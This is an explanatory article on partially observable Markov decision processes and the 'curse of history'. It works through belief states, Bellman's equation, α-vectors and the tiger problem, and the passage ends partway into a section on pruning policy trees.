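# The curse of history in partially observable planning: why optimal policies can need exponentially long descriptions

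## What is planning with hidden state, and why can an agent need its whole history?

The curse of history can arise when an agent must plan without seeing the true state of its world. The agent may have to base each action on everything it has done and observed so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The standard model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which operations researchers have studied since the 1960s and artificial intelligence researchers since the 1990s.

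Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) give several examples of planning with hidden state in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. In Battleship, each shot reveals a little of the opponent's layout. A parent deciding when to feed a baby has to guess how hungry the baby is from its fussiness and the time since the last feed. A robot may be unsure where it is in a building, and a doctor chooses a treatment from a patient's medical history without seeing the disease.

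In this literature, planning means computing how to act given a complete and correct model of the world, including every transition probability, sensor error rate and reward. The agent may still not know where it is. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, distinguish planning from learning, where the agent must also discover how an unknown environment behaves, and they note that learning involves all the computational difficulties of planning. So the difficulty described here is computational and doesn't come from a shortage of data.

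### An agent that sees the state

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the easier case, in which the agent always knows what state the world is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s. At each time step, the agent sees the state, acts and collects a reward, and the world moves to its next state.

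"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward, given by T and R, depend only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If tomorrow's weather depends on the last three days, a modeller can make the assumption hold by defining the state as "the weather of the last three days", which requires a larger set of states. The same method works when the agent cannot see the state, but the set of states it requires is then far larger.

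The agent tries to maximize its total reward, so the model must specify how far ahead to count rewards. With a finite horizon of H steps, the total is the sum of H rewards. With an infinite horizon, the usual approach is to multiply a reward t steps from now by βᵗ, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This keeps the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the discounted total also equals the expected undiscounted total of a run that stops with probability 1 − β after each step. At β = 0.95, such a run lasts 20 steps on average.

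A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its expected total reward. In an MDP, the best policy needs only the current state and, if the horizon is finite, the number of steps left. A planner finds it by working backwards. With one step left, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, and that reward is the state's value with one step to go. With two steps left, the planner scores each action by its immediate reward plus the average of those values over the states it may lead to, and keeps the best. It repeats this until it reaches the first step.

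Each round takes roughly (states × actions × states) multiplications, and there are H rounds. If the number of states, the number of actions and H are all at most K, the whole calculation takes time of order K⁴, as Dobson and colleagues state. The finished plan is a table with one entry for each state and step, so doubling the horizon doubles its size.

### An agent that sees only signals

A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. The agent receives an observation after each action and never sees the state.

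This model covers a wide range of sensors, as Boutilier and colleagues describe. At one extreme, the observation is the state, and the model reduces to an MDP. At the other, the agent gets the same observation at every step, so the sensor carries no information and the plan can only be a fixed sequence of actions. Their running example, an office robot, falls in between. When the robot checks for mail in the mailroom, its sensor reports mail 92% of the time if there is some and 5% of the time if there is none. Anywhere else, the sensor reports "no mail", whether or not mail is waiting.

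A run produces two records. One lists the states the world passed through, which determine how well the agent did. The other lists the agent's actions and observations in alternating order, from the first action up to the present. Boutilier and colleagues call this second record the observable history, and it is the only information the agent has about the run. From here on, "history" means the observable history.

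A policy for a POMDP is therefore a function from histories to actions. Its value is again the expected total reward, averaged over the starting state, the transitions and the sensor errors. An optimal policy has the highest possible value, and an ε-optimal policy has a value within ε of that. Choosing actions at random cannot improve on the best deterministic policy. As Dobson and colleagues explain, an agent that randomises is in effect picking a deterministic policy at random, so its expected reward is an average over those policies and cannot exceed the value of the best one.

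In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) warn against applying the MDP approach by treating the latest observation as the state. Several states may look identical but call for different actions, so even the best policy of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly. The agent needs to make some use of its past.

### The tiger problem

An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. It can open either door or listen. Cassandra and colleagues used this problem in 1994, and Kaelbling and colleagues gave it the following numbers. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening produces a report, "tiger on the left" or "tiger on the right", which is correct with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts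 with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The observation that follows opening a door gives no information about where the tiger is.

That makes two states, three actions and two observations. The model has no special category for information-gathering actions. Listening has a negative reward and does not affect the tiger, so it is worth doing only because it helps the agent choose later actions.

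Suppose the agent thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening a door at random yields (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so listening, which yields −1, is better. After one report of "left", the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Opening the right door now yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, which is still worse than listening.

Now compare two agents, each of which has listened twice since the tiger last moved. The first heard left, then left. That pair of reports has probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 if it is on the right. Since both positions were equally likely beforehand, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.7225/0.745, or 97%. The second agent heard right, then left. That pair has probability 0.1275 in either case, so the probability that the tiger is on the left is back to 50%. The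 expected immediate reward for opening the right door is therefore about +6.7 for the first agent and −45 for the second, even though both agents' last report was the same.

The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door if it is at least 90% sure. With two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen first, however sure the agent is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to waste its final step listening. It does better to listen first and save opening a door for the last step. With four or more steps left, an agent that is sure enough should again open a door immediately.

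### No fixed window of reports is enough

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses the standard definition of an m-step window policy, which picks its action from the m most recent observations and the actions between them, whereas a general policy may use the full history. In the tiger problem with an infinite horizon, no m-step window policy is exactly optimal, however large m is.

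Reports of "left" and "right" cancel one for one, so the optimal rule depends only on the lead, meaning how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other since it last opened a door. A lead of one makes that side 85% likely, a lead of two 97%, and a lead of three 99.5%. At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that opens a door at a lead of two earns an expected discounted total of about 19.4 from a fresh start. Waiting for a lead of three lowers this to 16.3, because the extra certainty does not make up for the extra listening. Opening at a lead of one lowers it to about −74. Opening at a lead of two is the best rule of any kind, and Kaelbling and colleagues read the same rule off their computed solution. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the long-horizon policy in the equivalent form of a threshold: listen until the tiger is unlikely enough to be behind one of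 the doors, then open that door.

Take an agent that has heard

R, L, R, L, …, R, L, L

since it last opened a door. Each R cancels against the L after it, and the final L is left over. The lead is one, so the agent should listen again. Now put one extra L at the front:

L, R, L, R, L, …, R, L, L.

The lead is two, so the agent should open the right-hand door. The lead did not reach two earlier in either sequence, so an agent following the optimal rule could have encountered either one. The sequences differ only in their first report. If the alternating stretch is longer than m steps, an agent with a window of m steps sees the same thing in both cases, so it must choose the same action in both and will be wrong in one. It loses about 9.5 in expected discounted reward if it opens the door at a lead of one, and about 0.7 if it keeps listening at a lead of two.

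The window is still not enough if the agent also knows how many steps have passed since the start. Suppose one agent hears L twice, opens the right-hand door, and then hears n pairs of R, L followed by a final L. Another hears a single L, then n + 1 pairs of R, L, then a final L. Both have taken 2n + 4 steps, and both spent the last 2n + 1 steps listening and heard the same sequence, but the first agent's lead is still one and the second's is still two.

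The need for a long history may matter little in practice. In the tiger problem, when the score is level, the next two reports cancel with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so ten cancelling pairs in a row occur about once in 860,000 tries. A window of moderate length loses very little in this problem. Certain conditions on a POMDP's sensors guarantee that a short window is nearly optimal, but the definition of a POMDP alone does not.

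In this example, the right action depends on the whole history, in the sense that a report from arbitrarily long ago can change it, but the agent does not have to store that history. It can keep a counter with the five values −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, add or subtract one after each report, open the appropriate door at either end, and then return to 0. The five-node diagram of the optimal policy that Cassandra and colleagues published in 1994 is this counter, with three nodes at which the agent listens, one at which it opens the left door and one at which it opens the right. An agent that follows the diagram only has to keep track of the current node while it acts, and needs no probabilities.

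The size of such a counter depends on the sensor's accuracy. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal agent had to wait for a lead of five, so the counter needed eleven values instead of five, even though the numbers of states, actions and observations stayed the same. They added that they knew of no bound on how large the optimal diagram can become relative to the size of the problem.

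### How many histories there are

Without a trick like the counter, a planner can use the method that Boutilier and colleagues describe for MDPs and enlarge the state until the Markov assumption holds. The obvious choice is to use the whole history as the state. The agent always knows its history, and the chances of the next observation and reward depend only on that history and the next action, so the planner can work backwards as before. This method is correct, but counting the histories shows how much computation it needs.

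Each step adds one action and one observation to the history. With A actions and O observations, any history can be extended in A × O ways, so there are (A × O)ᵗ histories after t steps. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) gives the same expression with slightly different indexing, and also defines the admissible histories, those that can actually occur from a given starting distribution. Some problems have a great many inadmissible histories, but the tiger problem has none because either report is possible after any action, so the number of admissible histories multiplies by six at every step.

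A deterministic policy needs only one entry per observation sequence, because the agent can work out its own past actions from the observations it received. That leaves Oᵗ cases after t steps, or 2ᵗ for the tiger, which is far fewer than the number of full histories but still exponential. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) describes policies this way, as functions of observation sequences up to the horizon k, and puts the space they take at 2 to a power proportional to k. If the sensor gives only one possible observation, the policy never branches, and the plan is a list of actions.

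A larger example is the robot version of laser tag that Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) used as a test in *Point-based value iteration*. The robot searches for an opponent that moves away from it, and it can see the opponent only when both are in the same cell. The model has 870 states, 5 actions and 30 observations, so a history can grow in up to 150 ways at each step.

| Steps taken | Tiger: histories (6ᵗ) | Tiger: observation sequences (2ᵗ) | Laser tag: upper limit on histories (150ᵗ) |
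|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 150 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 32 | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 1,024 | 5.8 × 10²¹ |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1,048,576 | 3.3 × 10⁴³ |
| 50 | 8.1 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

The optimal infinite-horizon counter for the tiger has five values in every row.

### Where the name comes from, and its two uses

The laser tag paper also named this growth the curse of history. In 2003 Pineau and colleagues tried to explain why value iteration, the backward calculation adapted to POMDPs, could not solve problems of realistic size. Most people already blamed the curse of dimensionality. An agent that is unsure of the state can summarise what it knows as a probability for each state, and with n states these probabilities form a space of n − 1 dimensions. A planner that covers this space with a grid needs a number of points exponential in n.

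Pineau and colleagues added a second reason, which they called "the curse of history". They compared value iteration to breadth-first search, which explores every option at one depth before going deeper. The planner starts from the empty history and extends it step by step, and the number of distinct histories it considers grows exponentially with the horizon. Methods for pruning these histories existed, but to Pineau and colleagues they seemed to change only the constant factors, not the rate of growth.

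They described the two curses as related, because a space with more dimensions has room for more distinct histories, but able to act independently. The tiger problem shows the curse of history without the curse of dimensionality. It has only two states, so a single number between 0 and 1 describes everything the agent knows about the tiger's position, but the number of possible histories still multiplies by six at every step. Conversely, a problem may have very many states but only a few histories that matter.

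The 2003 paper went further, arguing that history is the worse curse in most domains because the number of histories an algorithm keeps predicts its running time far better than the number of states does. This claim was about the exact algorithms of the day. The same three researchers put it more carefully in a 2006 journal article, *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, writing that the dominant curse depends on the problem and the solution technique. Exact algorithms typically suffer more from history. The researchers' own method, which plans only for a selected set of probability distributions, is designed to address the curse of history but is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

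In the 2006 article, the term's meaning also starts to broaden. In one place it refers to exponential growth in the number of possible histories, and in another to exponential growth in the number of plans contingent on what the agent comes to believe. By 2022 some authors had applied it to the policy itself. Golowich and colleagues explain the curse of history by saying that "an optimal policy could take exponential space even to describe". In 2026, Dobson and colleagues stayed closer to the older sense, writing that the planner may need to consider the entire history before choosing an action and that the set of possible histories is exponentially large.

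An optimal plan can be short even when the number of possible histories is huge, and the tiger problem is again the simplest case. Kaelbling and colleagues ran value iteration on a discounted version of it, increasing the number of remaining steps. The structure of the optimal plan stopped changing at 56 steps and stayed the same up to 105, where the calculation reached the limit of its numerical precision. An agent that has taken 56 steps could have any of about 4 × 10⁴³ histories, but the resulting plan was the counter, which can be described in one sentence.

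So a huge number of histories does not by itself imply a long policy, nor does it determine how much memory the agent needs while it acts or how long a planner needs to find the policy. If every good policy for some problem needed an exponentially long description, no planner could write one down in less than exponential time. The converse fails, since a short policy may still take very long to find.

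## How does a belief state replace the history in Bellman's recursion?

Bellman's recursion solves an MDP by calculating backward. It also works for a POMDP if the planner treats the whole history as the state.

Let Wₖ(h) be the highest expected total reward that the agent can still collect after history h, with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing to collect, so W₀(h) = 0. For larger k,

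Wₖ(h) = maxₐ [ E(reward | h, a) + β Σₒ Pr(o | h, a) Wₖ₋₁(h, a, o) ].

The first term in the brackets is the expected immediate reward for action a. The second averages the values of the lengthened histories over the possible next observations o, weighting each by its probability. The discount factor β equals 1 if the planner counts all rewards equally. Golowich and colleagues state the standard result that a policy is optimal if it picks a maximising action at every history.

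The table for this recursion has one entry per history. The calculation starts at the last step, and *Problems with Partial Information*, a chapter of lecture notes on optimal control, points out that a planner must go through every possible history to fill in that step alone. With A actions, O observations and H steps, the total time is of order (A × O)ᴴ.

But most of the detail in h is irrelevant. The expected reward for action a, Σₛ Pr(s | h) R(s, a), depends on h only through the probability of each present state, and so does the chance of each observation. So the planner can try to replace h with the list of probabilities Pr(s | h), one for each state. This list is called the belief state, or belief, and is written b.

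### Updating the belief

An agent that keeps a belief instead of a history needs a way to revise it after each step. Suppose it holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. It starts with a prediction. Before the observation arrives, the probability of being in state s′ is

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Next it takes account of the observation. Bayes' rule makes the probability of s′ given o proportional to two things multiplied together: the probability of s′ beforehand, and the probability of seeing o in s′. Let Z(s′, a, o) be the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The new belief is

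b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a), where Pr(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ Z(s′, a, o) b̄(s′).

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability that the agent would observe o, as calculated before the observation arrived.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east, in which the third is the goal. The robot's sensor detects the goal cell but cannot distinguish the other three. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot west, and if a wall blocks its way it stays put. It starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. After one attempt to move east, the predicted probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. If the sensor then doesn't detect the goal, the third probability drops to zero and the others, divided by their sum of 0.667, become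 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt to move east that also misses the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now probably in cell 4, although no single observation has distinguished that cell from cells 1 and 2.

With n states, the prediction takes about n² multiplications, because the probability of each of the n next states is a sum of n products. Bayes' rule adds only a small multiple of n. The laser tag problem has 870 states, so each update takes roughly 760,000 multiplications, no matter how many steps came before. If each state leads to only a few others, most transition probabilities are zero and the agent can skip those products. Pineau and colleagues reported in 2006 that robots could easily update beliefs over a million states in real time. At the time, computing exactly optimal policies seemed infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

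*Problems with Partial Information* notes that the agent in this model does not directly observe the rewards or costs it incurs. If it did, they could reveal something about the state, and the update above would ignore that evidence. A modeller who wants the agent to see its rewards has to include them in the observations.

### Why the belief is enough

If two histories, h and h′, lead to the same belief b with the same number of steps left, then any plan the agent follows from there gives each possible future the same probability after h as after h′.

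To prove this, fix a plan for the remaining k steps. The plan specifies an action now and an action after every possible sequence of new observations. Consider one particular future, in which the present state is s₀, the world then passes through s₁, …, sₖ, and the agent observes o₁, …, oₖ. The plan determines the actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ along the way. The probability of this future is

b(s₀) × T(s₀, a₀, s₁) Z(s₁, a₀, o₁) × … × T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, sₖ) Z(sₖ, aₖ₋₁, oₖ).

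The old history affects this product only through b(s₀). The other factors come from the model and the plan, because the Markov assumption makes the past irrelevant once the state is given. So each possible future has the same probability after h as after h′, and the plan has the same expected total reward after both.

The proof would fail if the agent's choice of action gave evidence about the state beyond what the history gives, as it would if the agent acted on information that the history doesn't record. *Problems with Partial Information* rules this out by noting that the action is a function of the history, so knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the history.

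Some optimal policy therefore depends only on the belief and the number of steps left. The same plans are available after h and h′, and each plan has the same value after both, so Wₖ(h) = Wₖ(h′). For the same reason, each action has the same score inside the brackets of the recursion. If the agent chooses an action with the highest score for each belief and number of steps left, breaking ties by a fixed rule, it picks a maximising action at every history, so its policy is optimal. With an infinite discounted horizon, the time left never changes, so the belief alone is enough.

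Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. Pineau and colleagues credit its use here to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström, citing his 1965 paper *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the first studies of control with incomplete state information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and the first explicit POMDP model to Drake. Monahan adds that Striebel proved the sufficiency of the belief for a wide class of control problems at about the same time as Åström's work. In their 1998 article, Kaelbling and colleagues summarized these results for artificial intelligence researchers and added a new exact algorithm.

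Other summaries of the history can also work in place of the belief. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) states that a summary is enough for Bellman's recursion if it determines the expected reward of each action and allows the agent to predict the summary's next value. The belief and the complete history both have these properties. In the tiger problem, the lead of one side's reports over the other's has them too, because each lead corresponds to exactly one belief. The five-value counter described earlier is smaller, but it only works for an agent that already follows the optimal rule. To decide whether to listen again at a lead of two, a planner has to evaluate a lead of three, which the counter cannot represent.

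How much the planner saves by using beliefs depends on how many histories share one. In the tiger problem, there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible histories after 20 steps, but they produce only 41 beliefs. Opening a door resets the belief to 50%, and otherwise the belief depends only on the lead, which can be any whole number from −20 to 20. The proof doesn't guarantee this much overlap, and in other problems almost every history may produce its own belief.

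A belief can also be a longer record than the history. It takes n numbers to store, even after only a few steps. If the hidden state is a real number, the belief is a probability curve, while the history is still a finite list, and *Problems with Partial Information* warns that the belief may then be larger. A well-known exception is the linear-Gaussian case, in which the state changes linearly and all the noise is normally distributed. The belief is then a normal distribution, so the agent only has to store its mean and covariance.

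### Bellman's equation over beliefs

Since histories with the same belief have the same value, the planner can write the value as a function of the belief. Let Vₖ(b) be the optimal value with k steps left, and let bᵃᵒ be the updated belief after action a and observation o. With V₀(b) = 0,

Vₖ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + β Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) Vₖ₋₁(bᵃᵒ) ].

The first sum is the immediate reward of action a, averaged over the states the agent may be in. If the model is correct, b(s) is the true probability of s given the history, so this average is the agent's true expected reward. This answers a concern Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge, that the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state.

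In the second sum, Pr(o | b, a) is the denominator from the belief update, and Vₖ₋₁(bᵃᵒ) is the reward the agent can expect from its next belief. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) notes that chance enters only through the observation, because the update itself is deterministic. Shani, Pineau and Kaplow note in *A Survey of Point-Based POMDP Solvers* that although there are infinitely many beliefs, an agent can reach at most A × O of them from any given belief in a single step.

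The benefit of an action that gathers information, such as listening for the tiger, shows up in the second sum.

An agent that acts on this equation has two parts, one that updates the belief and one that maps the belief to an action. *Problems with Partial Information* cautions that a designer cannot solve the two problems separately. An action affects both the state and the next observation, so a good action may earn less now but make the state easier to estimate later. The two problems do separate in the linear-Gaussian case with quadratic costs, where the best controller treats the mean of the belief as the true state. That shortcut fails with a finite set of hidden states, because the agent also needs to know how likely the most likely state is. An agent in the tiger problem that acted only on the most likely state would open the right-hand door as soon as it was 85% sure, for an expected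 immediate reward of −6.5.

### Why the value is a maximum of linear functions

A planner cannot store Vₖ(b) in a table, because there are infinitely many beliefs. But Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with finitely many steps left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief, so a finite list of vectors describes it exactly. They illustrated this with a machine-maintenance problem.

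The reason is easiest to see by fixing a plan. A policy tree is a plan written as a tree, with an action at each node and a branch for each possible observation. Suppose that tree p starts with action a and continues with subtree pₒ after observation o. Its expected total reward from state s is

αₚ(s) = R(s, a) + β Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ Z(s′, a, o) α(s′),

where the α on the right is the one belonging to pₒ. The list of these numbers, one for each state, is the tree's α-vector. An agent that doesn't know the state but has belief b can expect Σₛ b(s) αₚ(s) from the tree. This is linear in b, since the belief only supplies the weights for an average.

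For a finite horizon there are finitely many trees, and the agent may choose whichever is best at its current belief. So

Vₖ(b) = maxₚ Σₛ b(s) αₚ(s).

With two states, each tree's value is a straight line over the interval from 0 to 1, and Vₖ is the upper edge of these lines. With three states, the lines become planes over a triangle. Texts that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, such as *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), use the lower edge and get a concave function.

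Because the value function is convex in the belief, free information cannot reduce the expected value for an agent that acts optimally. A new observation can lead to several possible beliefs, whose probability-weighted average is the belief the agent would have had without the observation. For a convex function, the weighted average of the values at those beliefs is at least the value at the average belief.

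There appears to be a conflict between this straight-line picture and Bellman's equation over beliefs. The belief update divides by Pr(o | b, a), which itself depends on b, so bᵃᵒ is not a linear function of b. The induction proof in *Finite State Space Problems*, a later section of the chapter *Problems with Partial Information*, shows why no curve appears. Assume that Vₖ₋₁ is a maximum over a set of α-vectors. The equation uses Vₖ₋₁(bᵃᵒ) only after multiplying it by Pr(o | b, a), and

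Pr(o | b, a) × max over α of Σₛ′ α(s′) Z(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a) = max over α of Σₛ′ α(s′) Z(s′, a, o) b̄(s′).

The probability is the same for every α, so it can move inside the maximum, where it cancels. The remaining expression is linear in b̄, which is linear in b. A sum of such maxima is also a maximum of linear functions, and so is the largest of several such sums. Therefore, if the property holds for k − 1 steps, it holds for k.

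The same algebra gives the planner a method, usually called a backup, that doesn't require a list of histories or beliefs. For each action a, observation o and old vector α, the planner computes a vector whose entry for state s is Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Z(s′, a, o) α(s′). According to Shani and colleagues, this takes n² operations per vector. For each action, the planner then picks one of these vectors for every observation, adds them up, multiplies the sum by β and adds R(s, a) to the entry for each state s. Each combination of picks produces a candidate for the new set, so the set can grow very quickly. The planner can discard any candidate that is not the highest at any belief.

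For an infinite discounted horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues note that the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon approximates it arbitrarily closely. If two successive value functions differ by less than ε at every belief, acting on the latest one loses at most 2βε/(1 − β) compared with the optimum, or 38ε at β = 0.95.

### The tiger problem by hand

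In the tiger problem, let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction stage leaves p unchanged. A report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a report of "right" divides them by the same factor. Two reports of "left" in a row take p from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 0.97.

With one step left, each policy tree is a single action, and the three α-vectors are the rewards themselves. Writing the entry for "tiger on the left" first, they are (−1, −1) for listening, (10, −100) for opening the right-hand door and (−100, 10) for opening the left-hand door. At belief p, opening the right-hand door is worth

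10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

The expected reward for opening the door equals the −1 for listening when p = 99/110 = 0.9. An agent on its last step should therefore listen at a belief of 0.85 and open the door at 0.97, where its expected reward is about 6.7.

Now back up to two steps left, without discounting, for an agent at p = 0.85 that is thinking of listening. It will hear "left" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Its belief will then be 0.7225/0.745 = 0.97, and it should open the right-hand door. The contribution of that branch is

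0.745 × [10 × 0.7225/0.745 − 100 × 0.0225/0.745] = 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975.

The 0.745 cancels, as in the general argument. If the agent instead hears "right", with probability 0.255, its belief returns to 0.5 and its best action is to listen, for a reward of −1. Listening now is therefore worth −1 + 4.975 − 0.255 = 3.72. Opening the right-hand door now is worth −6.5, and listening on the last step adds −1, for a total of −7.5.

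The α-vector of this plan gives the same answer. The plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door after hearing "left" or listen again after hearing "right". If the tiger is on the left, the plan's value is −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, it is −1 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = −16.85. Weighting these values by the belief probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15, gives 3.72.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 two-step trees, one for each choice of first action and of a second action after each report. Five lines make up the upper edge:

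| First action | If the report is "left" | If the report is "right" | Value, tiger on left | Value, tiger on right | Best for p between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | Open left | Open left | −101 | 9 | 0 and 0.02 |
| Listen | Listen | Open left | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 and 0.39 |
| Listen | Listen | Listen | −2 | −2 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| Listen | Open right | Listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 and 0.98 |
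| Listen | Open right | Open right | 9 | −101 | 0.98 and 1 |

These ranges match the ones Kaelbling and colleagues computed. The tree that listens once and then opens the door opposite the side reported is worth −7.5 in either state, so listening twice always beats it. In the top and bottom rows, the agent is so sure that it opens the same door whatever the report. Opening that door first and listening afterwards has the same two values, so it would do equally well. Listening first is strictly better only for beliefs between 0.02 and 0.98.

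For the infinite horizon with β = 0.95, take the policy that opens a door at a lead of two. The two sides are symmetrical, so three unknowns are enough: v₀, v₁ and v₂, the values at leads of zero, one and two in either direction. Any report takes the agent from a lead of zero to a lead of one. From there, the next report agrees with the lead with probability 0.745. At a lead of two, the agent opens the door for an expected 6.678 and starts again. So

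v₀ = −1 + 0.95 v₁

v₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 v₂ + 0.255 v₀)

v₂ = 6.678 + 0.95 v₀.

Substituting the third equation into the second gives v₁ = 3.726 + 0.9146 v₀. Substituting that into the first gives v₀ = 2.540 + 0.8689 v₀, so v₀ = 2.540/0.1311, or about 19.4. Then v₁ = 21.4 and v₂ = 25.1. A free report at a lead of zero would therefore be worth about 2 points to the agent.

Bellman's equation also confirms that no other policy does better from the start. At a lead of zero, opening a door is worth −45 + 0.95 × 19.4 = −26.6, against 19.4 for listening. At a lead of one, opening is worth 11.9 and listening 21.4. At a lead of two, opening is worth 25.1 and listening once more 24.4. At any larger lead, one more report cannot bring the lead below two, so an agent that listens will open the same door on the next step. If opening now is worth x, listening is worth −1 + 0.95x. This is less than x whenever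 x is above −20, and x is already 27.8 at a lead of three. The policy therefore chooses a maximising action at every belief that an agent starting from 0.5 can reach. With discounting, Bellman's equation has only one bounded solution, so these are the optimal values.

### What the belief requires

The belief is correct only if the model is correct. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem believes its hearing is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. Once it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, it is 97% sure the tiger is there, but the true probability is 78%. Opening the other door then earns an average reward of −14.7, not the 6.7 the agent expects. Over an infinite run, it expects a total discounted reward of 19.4 but gets about −75. An agent that only listened would get −20.

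A modeller who is unsure of a parameter can make it part of the hidden state. If the accuracy may be either 65% or 85%, there are four hidden states instead of two, and the belief is a joint distribution over the tiger's position and the accuracy. This requires a starting probability for each accuracy, and the state space grows with each uncertain parameter.

The agent also has to know the starting distribution, because Bayes' rule only revises an existing belief. If the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.9, one report of "left" raises this to 0.98, and the agent should open the right-hand door. An agent that wrongly started from 0.5 would reach only 0.85 and would listen again. The planner doesn't need the starting distribution to compute Vₖ, which covers every belief. In the tiger problem, a wrong starting belief stops mattering once the agent opens a door.

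The third requirement is exact arithmetic. If all the probabilities in a model are fractions, the belief is a list of fractions whose numerators and denominators can gain digits at every step, so storing it exactly may take more and more memory. Real programs round these fractions. A small error in the belief changes the value at that moment only slightly. If no reward exceeds M in size and k steps are left, the undiscounted optimal value changes by at most kM times the sum of the absolute changes in the belief's entries. But later updates can magnify the error. In the tiger problem, beliefs of 1% and 3% that the tiger is on the left become about 5% and 15% after one report of "left".

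Rounding affects the planner as well as the agent. Kaelbling and colleagues found that value iteration on the tiger problem was extremely sensitive to the numerical precision of its comparisons and took longer to converge when the precision was higher. They suggested that some imprecision might be necessary for it to converge.

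## If a belief summarises the history, why can the plan still grow exponentially?

Updating a belief gets no harder as a run goes on, but the rule that turns beliefs into actions can grow. Poupart (2005), in *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that writing a policy in terms of histories is a problem because there are exponentially many of them, and writing it in terms of beliefs is a problem because the space of beliefs is continuous.

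The α-vectors solve the second problem for a finite horizon, but a planner may need an enormous number of them.

### Counting policy trees

Let Nₖ be the number of policy trees for k steps. There are A choices for the first action and Nₖ₋₁ choices of subtree for each of the O observations, so

Nₖ = A × (Nₖ₋₁)ᴼ, with N₁ = A.

In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, each extra step squares the number of possible policy trees and then triples it. There are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14,348,907 for four and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. For ten steps there are about 10⁴⁸⁸.

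Counting nodes gives the same numbers. A k-step tree has 1 + O + O² + … + Oᵏ⁻¹ nodes, and each node can hold any of the A actions. A five-step tree for the tiger problem has 31 nodes, so there are 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible trees. The size of a tree therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with that size.

The backup described earlier works with vectors instead of listing the trees, but without pruning it still produces one vector per tree. From N old vectors, the planner computes A × O × N transformed vectors, where A is the number of actions and O is the number of observations. It then combines these into Nᴼ sums per action, or A × Nᴼ in total. With 100 old vectors, three actions and five observations, there are 1,500 transformed vectors and 30 billion sums.

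### Pruning

Most policy trees are unnecessary because, at every belief, some other tree does at least as well. After deleting their vectors, the planner can build the next set from only the remaining ones, because at any belief the agent reaches after an observation, some remaining subtree does at least as well as any deleted one.

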